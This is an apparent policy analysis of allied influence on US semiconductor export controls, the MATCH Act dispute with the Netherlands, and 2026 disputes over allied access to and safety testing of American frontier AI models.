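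By September, the Commerce Department had offered South Korean officials a compromise, a "site license" under which it would review each factory's needs once a year, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025). At the end of December, a day or so before the old status ran out, the department granted Samsung and SK hynix a license to bring chipmaking equipment into China during 2026 (The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). They have to apply again for each later year.

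The annual licence was a clear loss for South Korea compared with the summer of 2025, because it replaced the companies' open-ended permission with one that Washington could refuse to renew every December. It was still a relief to the companies, which had feared having to apply for individual licences. When a government threatens an ally and then partly relents, the ally can look more influential than it is. The Dutch and Japanese exemption of December 2024 also followed an American threat.

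The two governments evidently discussed the problem, and the licence met a specifically Korean need, which is some evidence of allied influence. But the known proposal came from the Commerce Department, and American toolmakers also had good reason to want the factories to stay open, since the factories buy their equipment. No public account shows what Seoul asked for or whether the department would have closed the factories if Seoul had said nothing.

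The annual licences may have been fairly generous in practice. American officials had indicated that the licences were for maintaining production, not for expansion or major upgrades, according to IBS Electronics (2026), a components supplier. Yet by October 2026 Samsung and SK Hynix were upgrading their Chinese factories to make more advanced memory chips, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported, citing Reuters. Samsung said it was doing so in close cooperation with Washington.

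SK Hynix also tried to use investment as leverage. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, wanted a licence to install more equipment in unused space at its factory in Dalian, China, which makes NAND flash, the memory used in storage drives. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that SK Hynix had made the licence a condition for funding a new US factory, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *World’s most valuable memory chip maker to US* (2026). The company denied that it was seeking to expand capacity in Dalian (Radar Digital's *SK Hynix negotiates licenses in China for US project* (2026)).

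Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in Marcy, New York, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). Lee's *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (2026) reported that Solidigm dropped both plants in early December after struggling to get approval for the Dalian equipment.

The administration accepted investment from the UAE in return for chips but apparently would not accept $45 billion from a Korean company in return for a licence to equip a factory in China. This is probably because chips in Abu Dhabi can expand the market for American technology, while new machines in Dalian add to production in China, which American policy has tried to limit since 2022. Investment may get an ally better terms for its own purchases but do little for its companies' business in China.

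South Korea's strong position in memory chips has not protected it from pressure either. The opinion article *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) argues that Washington needs the country's cooperation. The US Trade Representative drew a different lesson. It found that Korean companies hold more than 70% of the world market for DRAM, the main working memory of computers, and 51% of NAND sales, and it proposed extra duties of up to 25% on Korean products. The tariffs are a way for the administration to make Korean companies build more chip factories in the United States. SK Hynix is still building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory.

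### Pax Silica and its members

In December 2025, while the South Korean licences were still undecided, the State Department launched Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, from critical minerals to chips and models. The group might have given allies a more regular way to influence American policy. According to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its declaration on 12 December, along with Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg. The State Department's launch text, republished in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, also lists the Netherlands and the UAE. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD attended as guests.

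The group grew quickly. India joined in February 2026, and ten more countries signed on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission signed for the EU the same day. The National (2026) reported 24 member countries by then. This broad membership is a disadvantage for the close allies in the group, because they share whatever access it brings with countries such as Kazakhstan.

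Pax Silica members can expect some practical benefits. Helberg announced a project called Pax Pass for partners that ship valuable AI products through Panama. The European Commission hoped for better coordination among trusted partners and new opportunities for European business (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). But there is no public sign that members have a right to be consulted before Washington changes its export rules. The State Department runs the group, while other parts of the government write those rules.

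Most of the visible requests have gone from Washington to the members. At the June summit, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration committing them to growth-friendly AI policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). By August, the State Department had prepared a letter telling the signatories of a June AI statement to choose between the American-led group and a rival Chinese one (ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026)). Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* says that Europe's lack of a coherent semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining position, even though it has ASML.

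Pax Silica membership gave no protection from the Commerce Department's draft rule of February 2026, which would have applied worldwide. When India joined that same month, Helberg declared that the members "say no to weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. The rule would have made nearly every member dependent on the department's permission to buy AI chips.

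Singapore, a close American partner but not a treaty ally, is a better test. It signed the declaration at the start, yet it is one of the five countries that need licences under the November rule. The rule followed allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, had passed Nvidia chips to China.

Singapore's government responded within a day, saying it did not condone companies that used their links with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore used their chips. Singapore had already done this in June 2025, when BIS inspected Megaspeed's site. Wong pointed out that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but used only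 1% of the chips (Tham 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

Poland had appealed to its loyalty as an ally when it objected to the tiered rule. Singapore instead offered something that addressed the stated reason for the restriction. Its home affairs ministry also complained that the US Justice Department and FBI had done little to help Singapore's investigations, despite repeated requests, according to *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026).

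On 17 November, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls. They agreed to work out practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology (CNA's *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026)). Two weeks later, Helberg praised Singapore's cooperation and said Washington wanted the country "to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres".

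That is the clearest public offer of a say that any Pax Silica member has received. But Helberg works for the State Department, which did not write the rule, and Singapore got the offer only after the rule had taken effect. Singapore's direct talks with Kessler may matter more than its Pax Silica membership. In late November, its deputy prime minister still could not confirm whether Nvidia had stopped shipping servers to the country.

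## The bill to bind allied makers of chip machines, April to December 2026

On 2 April 2026, three weeks after the Commerce Department withdrew its draft rule on chip exports, members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies a fixed period to copy American controls on selling chipmaking machines to China. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to control that country's exports itself. Governments had settled earlier disputes over ASML's machines by negotiation, without setting a deadline for the Dutch to agree.

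Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced a Senate version the same day. Ricketts had led the senators who complained in 2025 that the tiered rule on AI chips left out key allies, but he now wanted to overrule allied governments on their own companies' exports.

### How the original bill worked

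The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) gave officials at the Commerce and State Departments 60 days to list the machines and Chinese factories that needed controls.

The ban covered the whole of China for the most important machines, defined as those that no hostile country could make in large numbers and at comparable quality. Officials had to count among these all DUV immersion lithography machines, cryogenic etching tools (which cut very deep, narrow holes at low temperature), cobalt deposition equipment, and tools for making the vertical connections in stacked chips. Allied governments would have had to refuse licences to sell or service any of them, except at factories that foreign companies already owned in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

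For certain Chinese buyers, the ban covered every item subject to American law, including ordinary tools and spare parts. It applied to factories making advanced chips and to all factories owned by SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, or any Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. It also applied to any factory these companies had ever owned and to the factories of their partners in joint ventures or research agreements.

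The bill would have required American diplomats to start asking allies for matching controls as soon as it became law. After 150 days, officials would have had to certify to Congress that every ally making chip machines had adopted the controls, or name those that had not. The United States would then have controlled exports from the named countries. Officials could have extended the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps".

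American law would have applied to a Dutch machine if it contained any controlled American content, or a chip presumably made with the help of American tools. Officials could also have forbidden suppliers to sell American components for machines bound for China. This would work even if the Dutch government rejected American jurisdiction over the finished machine, because ASML can't ship a machine without essential components.

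An ally could have had the American controls lifted by adopting its own. If officials later decided that the ally had weakened its controls, they would have had to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. The law would have expired after five years.

### The sponsors' case

*Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) describes two gaps that the bill addressed. China could get around controls on named companies by using front companies and subsidiaries. Allied companies could also sell tools and servicing that American companies could not, so they took the business the Americans had given up. Ricketts said this "puts American companies last".

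The complaint about servicing is well founded, since the Netherlands had resisted American requests to stop servicing machines. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who endorsed the bill, says chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest, but only America's third largest.

China's use of immersion machines to make AI chips is a better argument for banning them than fairness to American companies. SMIC used the machines to make AI chips for Huawei, and Senator Chuck Schumer, a co-sponsor, said the bill would stop a flow of equipment that China "desperately needs". Fairness is a poor argument because American companies have almost no share of the market for lithography machines, so the ban would not help any large American competitor of ASML.

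Ricketts's office published endorsements only from people at think tanks and policy groups, and none from a toolmaker. One was from Saif Khan, a former Biden official who had called the Commerce Department's draft chip rule "overly broad" a month earlier. He thought the MATCH Act would "decisively close gaps" in the controls on chipmaking tools. His two positions are consistent, since the chip rule would have restricted what allies could buy for themselves and the bill restricts what they can sell to China. But they show how isolated the Netherlands was in Washington, because even some experts who had objected to burdening allies in March wanted to compel them in April.

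### What changed within three weeks

The bill alarmed toolmakers in the United States and abroad. By 16 April Baumgartner had a milder version, and Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) attributed the changes to pushback from allies and American technology companies. Baumgartner offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), dated 20 April, two days before the committee planned to vote.

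| Provision | Original bill | April substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Listing machines and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences for sales | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing | Policy of denial | Licence required, no stated policy of denial |
| Machines banned throughout China | DUV immersion, cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition and others by name | Equipment in listed American control categories, still including DUV immersion |
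| Chinese chipmakers | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and their partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC factories already under American restrictions |
| Chinese toolmakers | Covered | Covered |
| Existing foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt | Exempt |
| Expiry | Five years | Five years |

The substitute set the House deadline at 240 days, or 300 with the full extension. The original had already allowed up to 240 days with its full extension, so the latest possible date moved by only 60 days. If the president signed the substitute on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 28 August 2027, or 27 October with the extension.

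The change still matters for a government that needs time to write a rule. In 2023 the Dutch rule on immersion machines took effect 217 days after the January understanding with Washington. On that schedule the Netherlands would have missed the original deadline by more than two months, but it could have met the new one if it had agreed to the American terms almost immediately.

A presumption of denial is also a little less strict than a policy of denial. Under a presumption, officials refuse by default, but an applicant can try to persuade them to make an exception.

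The change on servicing could be worth more, because ASML has many machines in China that need maintenance. Reuters reported that applications to service them would no longer face a policy of denial, but the substitute's wording is less clear. It requires officials to certify every year that the United States and its allies review servicing licences "under the same standard". This could mean that American and allied officials use the same standard as each other, or that both apply the presumption of denial in the preceding clause. Under the second reading, ASML's engineers would be only slightly better off than under the original bill.

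Removing Huawei's name probably made less difference than it seems, because the substitute still covers any Chinese-owned factory in China that makes advanced chips. Hua Hong gained more if its factories make only older types of chip.

### Where the substitute is stricter

Some of the new wording is worse for allies. The original bill would restore American controls if an ally weakened its rules, and the substitute would also restore them if the ally weakened its rules through "licensing administration policies or practices". The Netherlands could lose its exemption by approving too many sales, even if its rules stayed the same. The Dutch government had bargained for years to keep the power to decide on individual sales, and this clause would let Washington supervise how it used that power.

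The substitute also mentions removing existing licence exemptions for allied countries as one way to extend American controls. The exemption that the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the Netherlands and Japan in December 2024 is an obvious candidate. The substitute requires the head of the bureau to write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers, explaining their new obligations under American law and the penalties for breaking it. American officials approached ASML directly in late 2023, when they wanted it to cancel shipments, and the bill would make such direct contact routine.

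Other additions protect American companies. Officials could not extend the deadline in a way that would harm American companies' technology leadership over allied ones. Under another clause, nothing in the bill directs officials to impose controls on American companies that allied controls do not match in practice. American toolmakers had good reason to fear unmatched controls after Washington restricted them first in October 2022, and this clause addresses that fear.

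### Who gained from the changes

Reuters did not report who had asked for which change, so the best available evidence is who benefited. The bill dropped its countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam Research of California and Tokyo Electron of Japan both make. It kept the ban on immersion machines, for which ASML is by far the largest supplier. A restriction seems to have been easier to remove if it would also have cost an American company sales.

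Tokyo Electron may have been lucky, in Brian Barry's sense, that an American company made the same kind of tool. The dropping of Hua Hong is no better evidence of allied influence, because companies in all three countries could benefit from selling to it.

The softer treatment of servicing is the best sign that allies influenced the bill. The change came after they had complained, and few others seem to have had much reason to want it. Reuters called the servicing provision controversial for foreign firms. American companies were already barred from much of this work, so they had little to gain from letting ASML and Tokyo Electron continue, and if anything would have benefited from a ban. But there is no public record of what the allied governments asked for in April, and Baumgartner may have made the change to win votes from colleagues who thought the bill went too far.

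The longer deadline, which looks like another gain for the allies, also applied to American companies. The same clause gave the Commerce Department 240 days, instead of 150, to write new controls for them, so they would have had three more months of sales in China.

Lobbying filings don't show whether lobbying changed the bill. Tokyo Electron's American subsidiary lobbied Congress on export controls in the quarter when the bill changed, but its filing is equally consistent with a successful campaign against the ban on cryogenic etching and an unsuccessful one against the rest of the bill.

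ASML declined to comment on the new version in April. It has since criticised the bill several times, arguing that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites the trade publication Digitimes. China accounts for about 20% of the company's sales this year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk.

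### Japan and South Korea

Neither Japan nor South Korea appears to have protested publicly as the Dutch did. Their silence is weak evidence about their views, because both may have preferred to complain in private. Japan was also discreet during the 2023 negotiations.

Both countries also had less reason to complain after April. Japan's most prominent toolmaker no longer faced a countrywide ban on its cryogenic etching tools, although it would still lose business from the Chinese factories that the substitute covers. South Korea's main concern in China is the factories that Samsung and SK Hynix own there, and both versions of the bill exempted them. The two companies might even benefit, because the bill would make it harder for CXMT and YMTC, their Chinese competitors in memory chips, to expand.

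Without evidence of what Seoul asked for, the exemption for foreign-owned factories can't be counted as a Korean success. South Korean lobbying might explain it, but American toolmakers also had a reason to want it, because they want to keep selling to Samsung and SK Hynix. The exemption also protects factories owned by American companies, and the sponsors described it from the beginning as an exception for "U.S.- or allied-controlled" factories.

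With Japan and South Korea quiet, the Netherlands lost the partners whose products overlapped most with American ones. It turned to Europe instead.

### Into the defence bill

By late November the MATCH Act's supporters planned to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets American defence policy. The House and Senate each write a version of the defence bill, negotiators combine them, and both chambers vote on the result as a whole. A member who opposed only the MATCH Act would have to vote against the rest of the defence bill too.

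Congress was due to vote in mid-December, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a report from the Dutch news agency ANP. ANP thought there was almost no chance of defeating the MATCH Act while it remained tied to the defence bill. Congress had not voted by 4 December.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) noted that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill by mid-October. Neither ANP nor Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026) specifies whether one of those bills already contained the MATCH Act or whether negotiators were to add it. This matters to the Dutch because negotiators can leave out a provision that neither chamber has passed more easily than one that both have.

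The deadline in the combined text is uncertain too. On 27 November EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) still put it at 150 days. The article may have repeated an old figure from April. But Ricketts's office also gave 150 days when it announced the Senate version, so negotiators could be working from that text rather than the House substitute. If so, the Netherlands could lose the extra time allies gained in April, and perhaps the milder terms on servicing.

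President Trump's position is also unclear. In 2025 his administration pressed the Dutch to limit servicing, which is one of the bill's aims. But Reuters reported in April that Congress was acting because the administration had held back new controls and loosened the limits on advanced chips for China. Trump might dislike a law that sets deadlines for him if he wants a free hand in negotiations with Beijing. However, to block it after Congress passed it, he would have to veto the whole defence bill.

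### The Dutch campaign

At first, the Netherlands directed most of its visible lobbying at the administration. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma held talks with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in June, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten was still confident of a compromise in late September, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026). On 18 November, Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) that the Dutch government had called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners.

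A week later in Beijing, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls and that he opposed measures with effects beyond a country's borders, according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online (*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). Dutch ministers took the same position at home, but stating it in Beijing probably didn't help with members of Congress who already suspected allies of putting their trade with China first.

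On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament how the government planned to oppose the bill. He hoped to stop it with help from the German and French governments and the European Commission. If that failed, the Dutch would urge Washington not to enforce the law and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's Global Times that cited Reuters.

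The parliament was slightly more flexible. It called on Congress not to pass the bill "in this form", according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026). Congress could satisfy that request by softening the bill, perhaps on servicing or the deadline, but Sjoerdsma's objection to American rules on Dutch exports would still apply.

On 27 November Jetten said he would raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The News International's *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH ACT chip export controls with Trump* (2026). He had not yet done so when he called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December. President Emmanuel Macron, standing beside him, said Europe must show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure, but did not mention the United States.

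The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, warning that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). On 4 December Jetten announced that the cabinet would send its own letter. He called the bill unnecessary given existing rules and agreements, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

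The letters came late, when Congress was about to vote and negotiators may already have settled much of the text. In April, companies and allies had won large changes within two weeks, before the first committee vote. The Dutch government may have lobbied members of Congress in private throughout the year, and Reuters' account of allied pushback in April suggests that somebody was lobbying them then. But if the public letters were its first serious approach to Congress, it had spent about eight months lobbying mainly officials who could not vote on the bill.

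### European support

EU trade ministers discussed the bill on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on POLITICO. Several ministers raised it with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Xinhua does not report any reply from him.

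Germany has its own reasons to object, since ASML buys essential parts from two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf. Zeiss warned that the measures would put a disproportionate burden on European companies. The April substitute gives optics and lasers as examples of components that officials should consider controlling. It counts any friendly country that makes such components as an "allied supplier country", so Germany too might have to match American controls, which it had resisted doing before 2025.

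The Netherlands has more open support from other governments than Poland had in 2025. Poland is not among the five countries Xinhua names, although other governments may not have spoken at the meeting.

This support makes an EU response more credible, but it's hard to see how it changes votes in Congress. The EU is not part of the negotiations over the defence bill, and the ministers announced no specific countermeasure. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič instead offered closer coordination with Washington "on an equal footing". He said controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed".

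### Why the Dutch arguments may not persuade Congress

Šefčovič also said that European export controls were effective and that there was "no leakage", a phrase Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) also reported. This doesn't really answer the sponsors, because leakage usually means that goods reach a forbidden buyer, and the sponsors mostly object to sales and servicing that European governments allow.

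Jetten's point about existing agreements is better, because the Netherlands already requires licences for immersion machines from the 1970i upwards. For those machines, the bill would mainly change how officials decide applications, making refusal the norm where the Dutch government now decides case by case. So the two sides disagree more about individual sales and servicing than about which machines need a licence. But Congress has no obvious reason to leave those decisions to the Dutch if it thinks they have approved too many sales.

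The sovereignty argument has the same weakness. It is strong in the Netherlands and in Brussels, where governments have a direct interest in the principle, but in Washington the bill's sponsors can reply that the Netherlands would keep its own system as long as it reached the same results. The Dutch government accepted roughly this narrow kind of sovereignty in September 2024, when it took back licensing of two older machines after agreeing to control them.

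ASML and the Dutch parliament have a more promising argument for Congress, because it appeals to an American interest. If Chinese factories can't buy immersion machines, they will put more money into Chinese ones, and the West may lose both the market and its influence over China. The bill's sponsors want to keep China behind, so they have to take this argument seriously.

The argument depends on how quickly China could build a good immersion machine. If CSIS's earlier estimate of decades is even roughly right, a ban would slow China down for a long time before it backfired. China already has strong reasons to develop its own machines, since it can't buy EUV machines and has seen the controls tighten almost every year. The bill would add to that pressure, but ASML has not shown publicly how much difference that would make.

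The bill would also adapt poorly if ASML turned out to be right. Officials would have to review the list of machines every year and consider whether China can make comparable ones. But the text requires the list to include at least immersion machines, so on its plain wording the ban on them would continue even after China had learned to make its own.

### What the Dutch could still get

The public campaign since November has led to no known change in the bill. The Netherlands could still persuade negotiators to remove the MATCH Act from the defence bill or to keep the milder House text. The parliament's phrase "in this form" fits the second aim, which is more modest and more realistic.

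If the bill passes, the government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it. The Commerce Department set an encouraging precedent in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the tiered chip rule, its own regulation from the previous administration. Ignoring this law would be much more conspicuous, because Congress would have written it and officials would have to report to two congressional committees on which allies had complied.

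The government may achieve more by asking for a generous interpretation. The House substitute lets an ally use "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect" instead of copying the American rules exactly. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, would decide with the Secretary of State whether an ally's controls qualify, in coordination with the defence and energy secretaries. The Netherlands might, for example, offer to refuse all sales to SMIC's advanced factories and ask in return to keep servicing older machines elsewhere in China. Officials who wanted good relations with the Dutch could accept that as equivalent, although they would have to defend the decision to Congress.

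Jetten's talk with Trump could matter even if it comes too late to change the bill, because Trump's officials would decide whether Dutch controls are good enough.

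## Whether allied influence reaches the AI laboratories

Most allied requests to Washington since 2019 have concerned trade in chips and the machines that make them. These requests could affect frontier AI only by changing where companies build computing power or how fast Chinese developers advance. If the Netherlands persuaded Congress to drop the MATCH Act, for example, no American AI developer would have to train, test or release a model differently. In June 2026, allies also began asking about the American models themselves.

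The value of any such request depends on two things:

expected effect = rise in the chance of a policy change × effect of that change on frontier AI

The first factor is what Brian Barry called decisiveness. Allies have swayed Washington on rules that hardly matter to AI and have failed to change others that matter a great deal.

### Where companies build computing power

Allied complaints probably did little to end the tiered chip rule and its limits on where companies could put computing power. Even if the complaints had been the deciding factor, they would not have changed much, because Poland expected to stay far below its cap and would have bought about as many chips either way.

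The rule could have mattered more to investors, who might have avoided a country with an uncertain supply of chips, but they had only four months to react to it. Comparing the data centres that companies planned in Poland and Germany before and after May 2025 would be a better test than the two governments' statements.

Domestic problems can matter more than American rules. Britain was in the first tier and could have bought as many chips as it liked. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that industrial electricity cost three times as much in Britain as in America, and that 80% of the country's working data centre capacity was still in London despite billions in promised investment for the north-east. A British government that wanted more computing power at home would probably gain more from cheaper electricity than from any concession it could get in Washington.

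### How fast Chinese developers advance

Allied resistance probably had its largest effect on frontier AI in China. Trade data are strong evidence that Chinese factories bought better lithography machines before the Dutch controls took full effect. The evidence of an effect on chip production is weaker, because public figures do not show how many of Huawei's processors were made with machines that an earlier ban would have stopped. The evidence of an effect on AI models is weaker still. Chinese developers also bought Nvidia chips that Washington allowed them to buy, so nobody can show that a good Chinese model depended on machines exported under a Dutch licence.

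Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones. In June 2026 more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, some from Nvidia and Adobe, argued in an open letter that Anthropic's newest models were only an incremental advance over rivals such as the freely available Chinese model Kimi 2.7, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The signatories were asking Washington to lift a restriction, so they had a reason to play down the gap. Even if they were right, that would not show that Dutch delay kept the gap small.

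### Requests for access to Anthropic's models, June 2026

Washington can change what American laboratories do, so an ally that could influence its orders to them would have real influence over frontier AI. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 against foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models applied even to foreigners on the company's own staff, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a limited release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees this was "not our preferred long term model".

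Several allies tried to influence Washington. Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for a British exemption. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, The Next Web reported. Officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restriction for everybody, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, asked the United States to explain the loss of access, the Spanish news agency EFE reported in ABC Color's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026).

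Other governments raised the matter at the G7 summit in Évian, France. At the opening dinner on 15 June, officials from several countries discussed wider access with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The idea was to let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the restricted models. The European Union was separately seeking access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to study its risks.

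Lutnick first eased the controls eleven days after the dinner, also for "trusted partners." The shared phrase is weak evidence of allied influence. Hürriyet Daily News' *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* reports that those partners were all American and that Lutnick, in his letter, credited Anthropic's work with the government on the models' risks. The phrase may also have been Lutnick's own, since the diplomats were describing a conversation with him.

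Washington lifted the controls on 30 June. Britain regained access at the same time as everyone else, as American officials had predicted. Anthropic also resumed expanding Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. The company had planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). It already had users in more than 15 countries before the ban, so resuming the expansion restored an earlier arrangement and was not a new concession to allies.

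Britain's request for an exemption clearly failed. The allies' more general wish came true, but many Americans shared it. Anthropic's managers were negotiating at the Commerce Department on the Monday of the G7 dinner. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors complained about ad hoc decisions on access, and that one warned delays could lower the laboratories' valuations. The G7 talks may have made Lutnick act a little sooner. The summit ended with a joint promise of closer cooperation on AI, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), but the G7 has no formal powers.

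Allies were in a weaker position afterwards than in May. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of partners for restricted models, although a White House official called participation voluntary (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The European Commission said it was looking forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos, but if CNBC is right, access would also need the US government's approval.

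### Britain's testing institute, September and October 2026

Britain's next dispute with Washington was over testing. Its AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and the risk of misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give it models before release under voluntary agreements, Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026.

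On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems first, and added, "Because they're American companies." Anthropic did not give the institute its new Mythos 5.1 model, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

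The White House changed its mind within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had restored the institute's access after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain would keep its early access and said the government had been "working closely" with Washington to retain it. He also said the institute had received Gemini 4 Argon, a model Google was holding back from the public over safety concerns (Japan Today, *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*).

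This is the best documented case of an ally's lobbying changing something that frontier laboratories do. Narayan wanted one specific thing, Washington granted it 17 days after the dispute became public, and the country that had asked for it benefited most. Nvidia's role makes it hard to assign credit for the end of the tiered rule, but the company had no obvious stake in who tests a model.

The reversal may have had other causes. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives no reason for it but describes it as part of a softer American position on international AI safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had recently been involved in such incidents during testing, and officials may have wanted more testing by anyone competent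 to do it. The Americans may also have finished their own review, since the September request was for a delay. The account that credits Narayan comes from a single newspaper, and British officials had good reason to encourage it. His lobbying probably made some difference, at least to the timing.

Britain may have done better in October than in June because it was asking to do work that was useful to the laboratories and perhaps to Washington. In June it had asked for an exemption that would have let British hospitals and banks use models Washington considered unsafe, and every other ally would have wanted the same. Bloomberg has called the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and Brad Smith of Microsoft told the BBC that Britain was the leader in testing.

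However, the lobbying only restored what Britain had before September. Access to a model is also not the same as influence over it, because the agreements are voluntary and a developer can read the institute's findings and release the model unchanged. Narayan himself made the fairly modest claim to Reuters that access gave Britain a window into frontier development. Showing that the October reversal affected a model would require identifying a flaw that the institute found and the developer then fixed.

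### Rules for frontier developers

Allied governments have said a good deal about how developers should behave, but mostly not as requests to Washington. At a G7 lunch on 17 June, allied leaders were responding to proposals from the companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to shape international AI rules, and Altman proposed an international forum for testing. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the idea of a coalition and that the lunch produced nothing binding.

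Britain has since taken more initiative. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister, told the United Nations in September that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common safety standards. In his October speech, Narayan urged laboratories not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. Neither Burnham, who was addressing other governments, nor Narayan, who was addressing the companies, was asking for a particular American law. The G20 plan comes closest because the United States is a member, but Butcher notes Trump's argument that American developers should largely police themselves.

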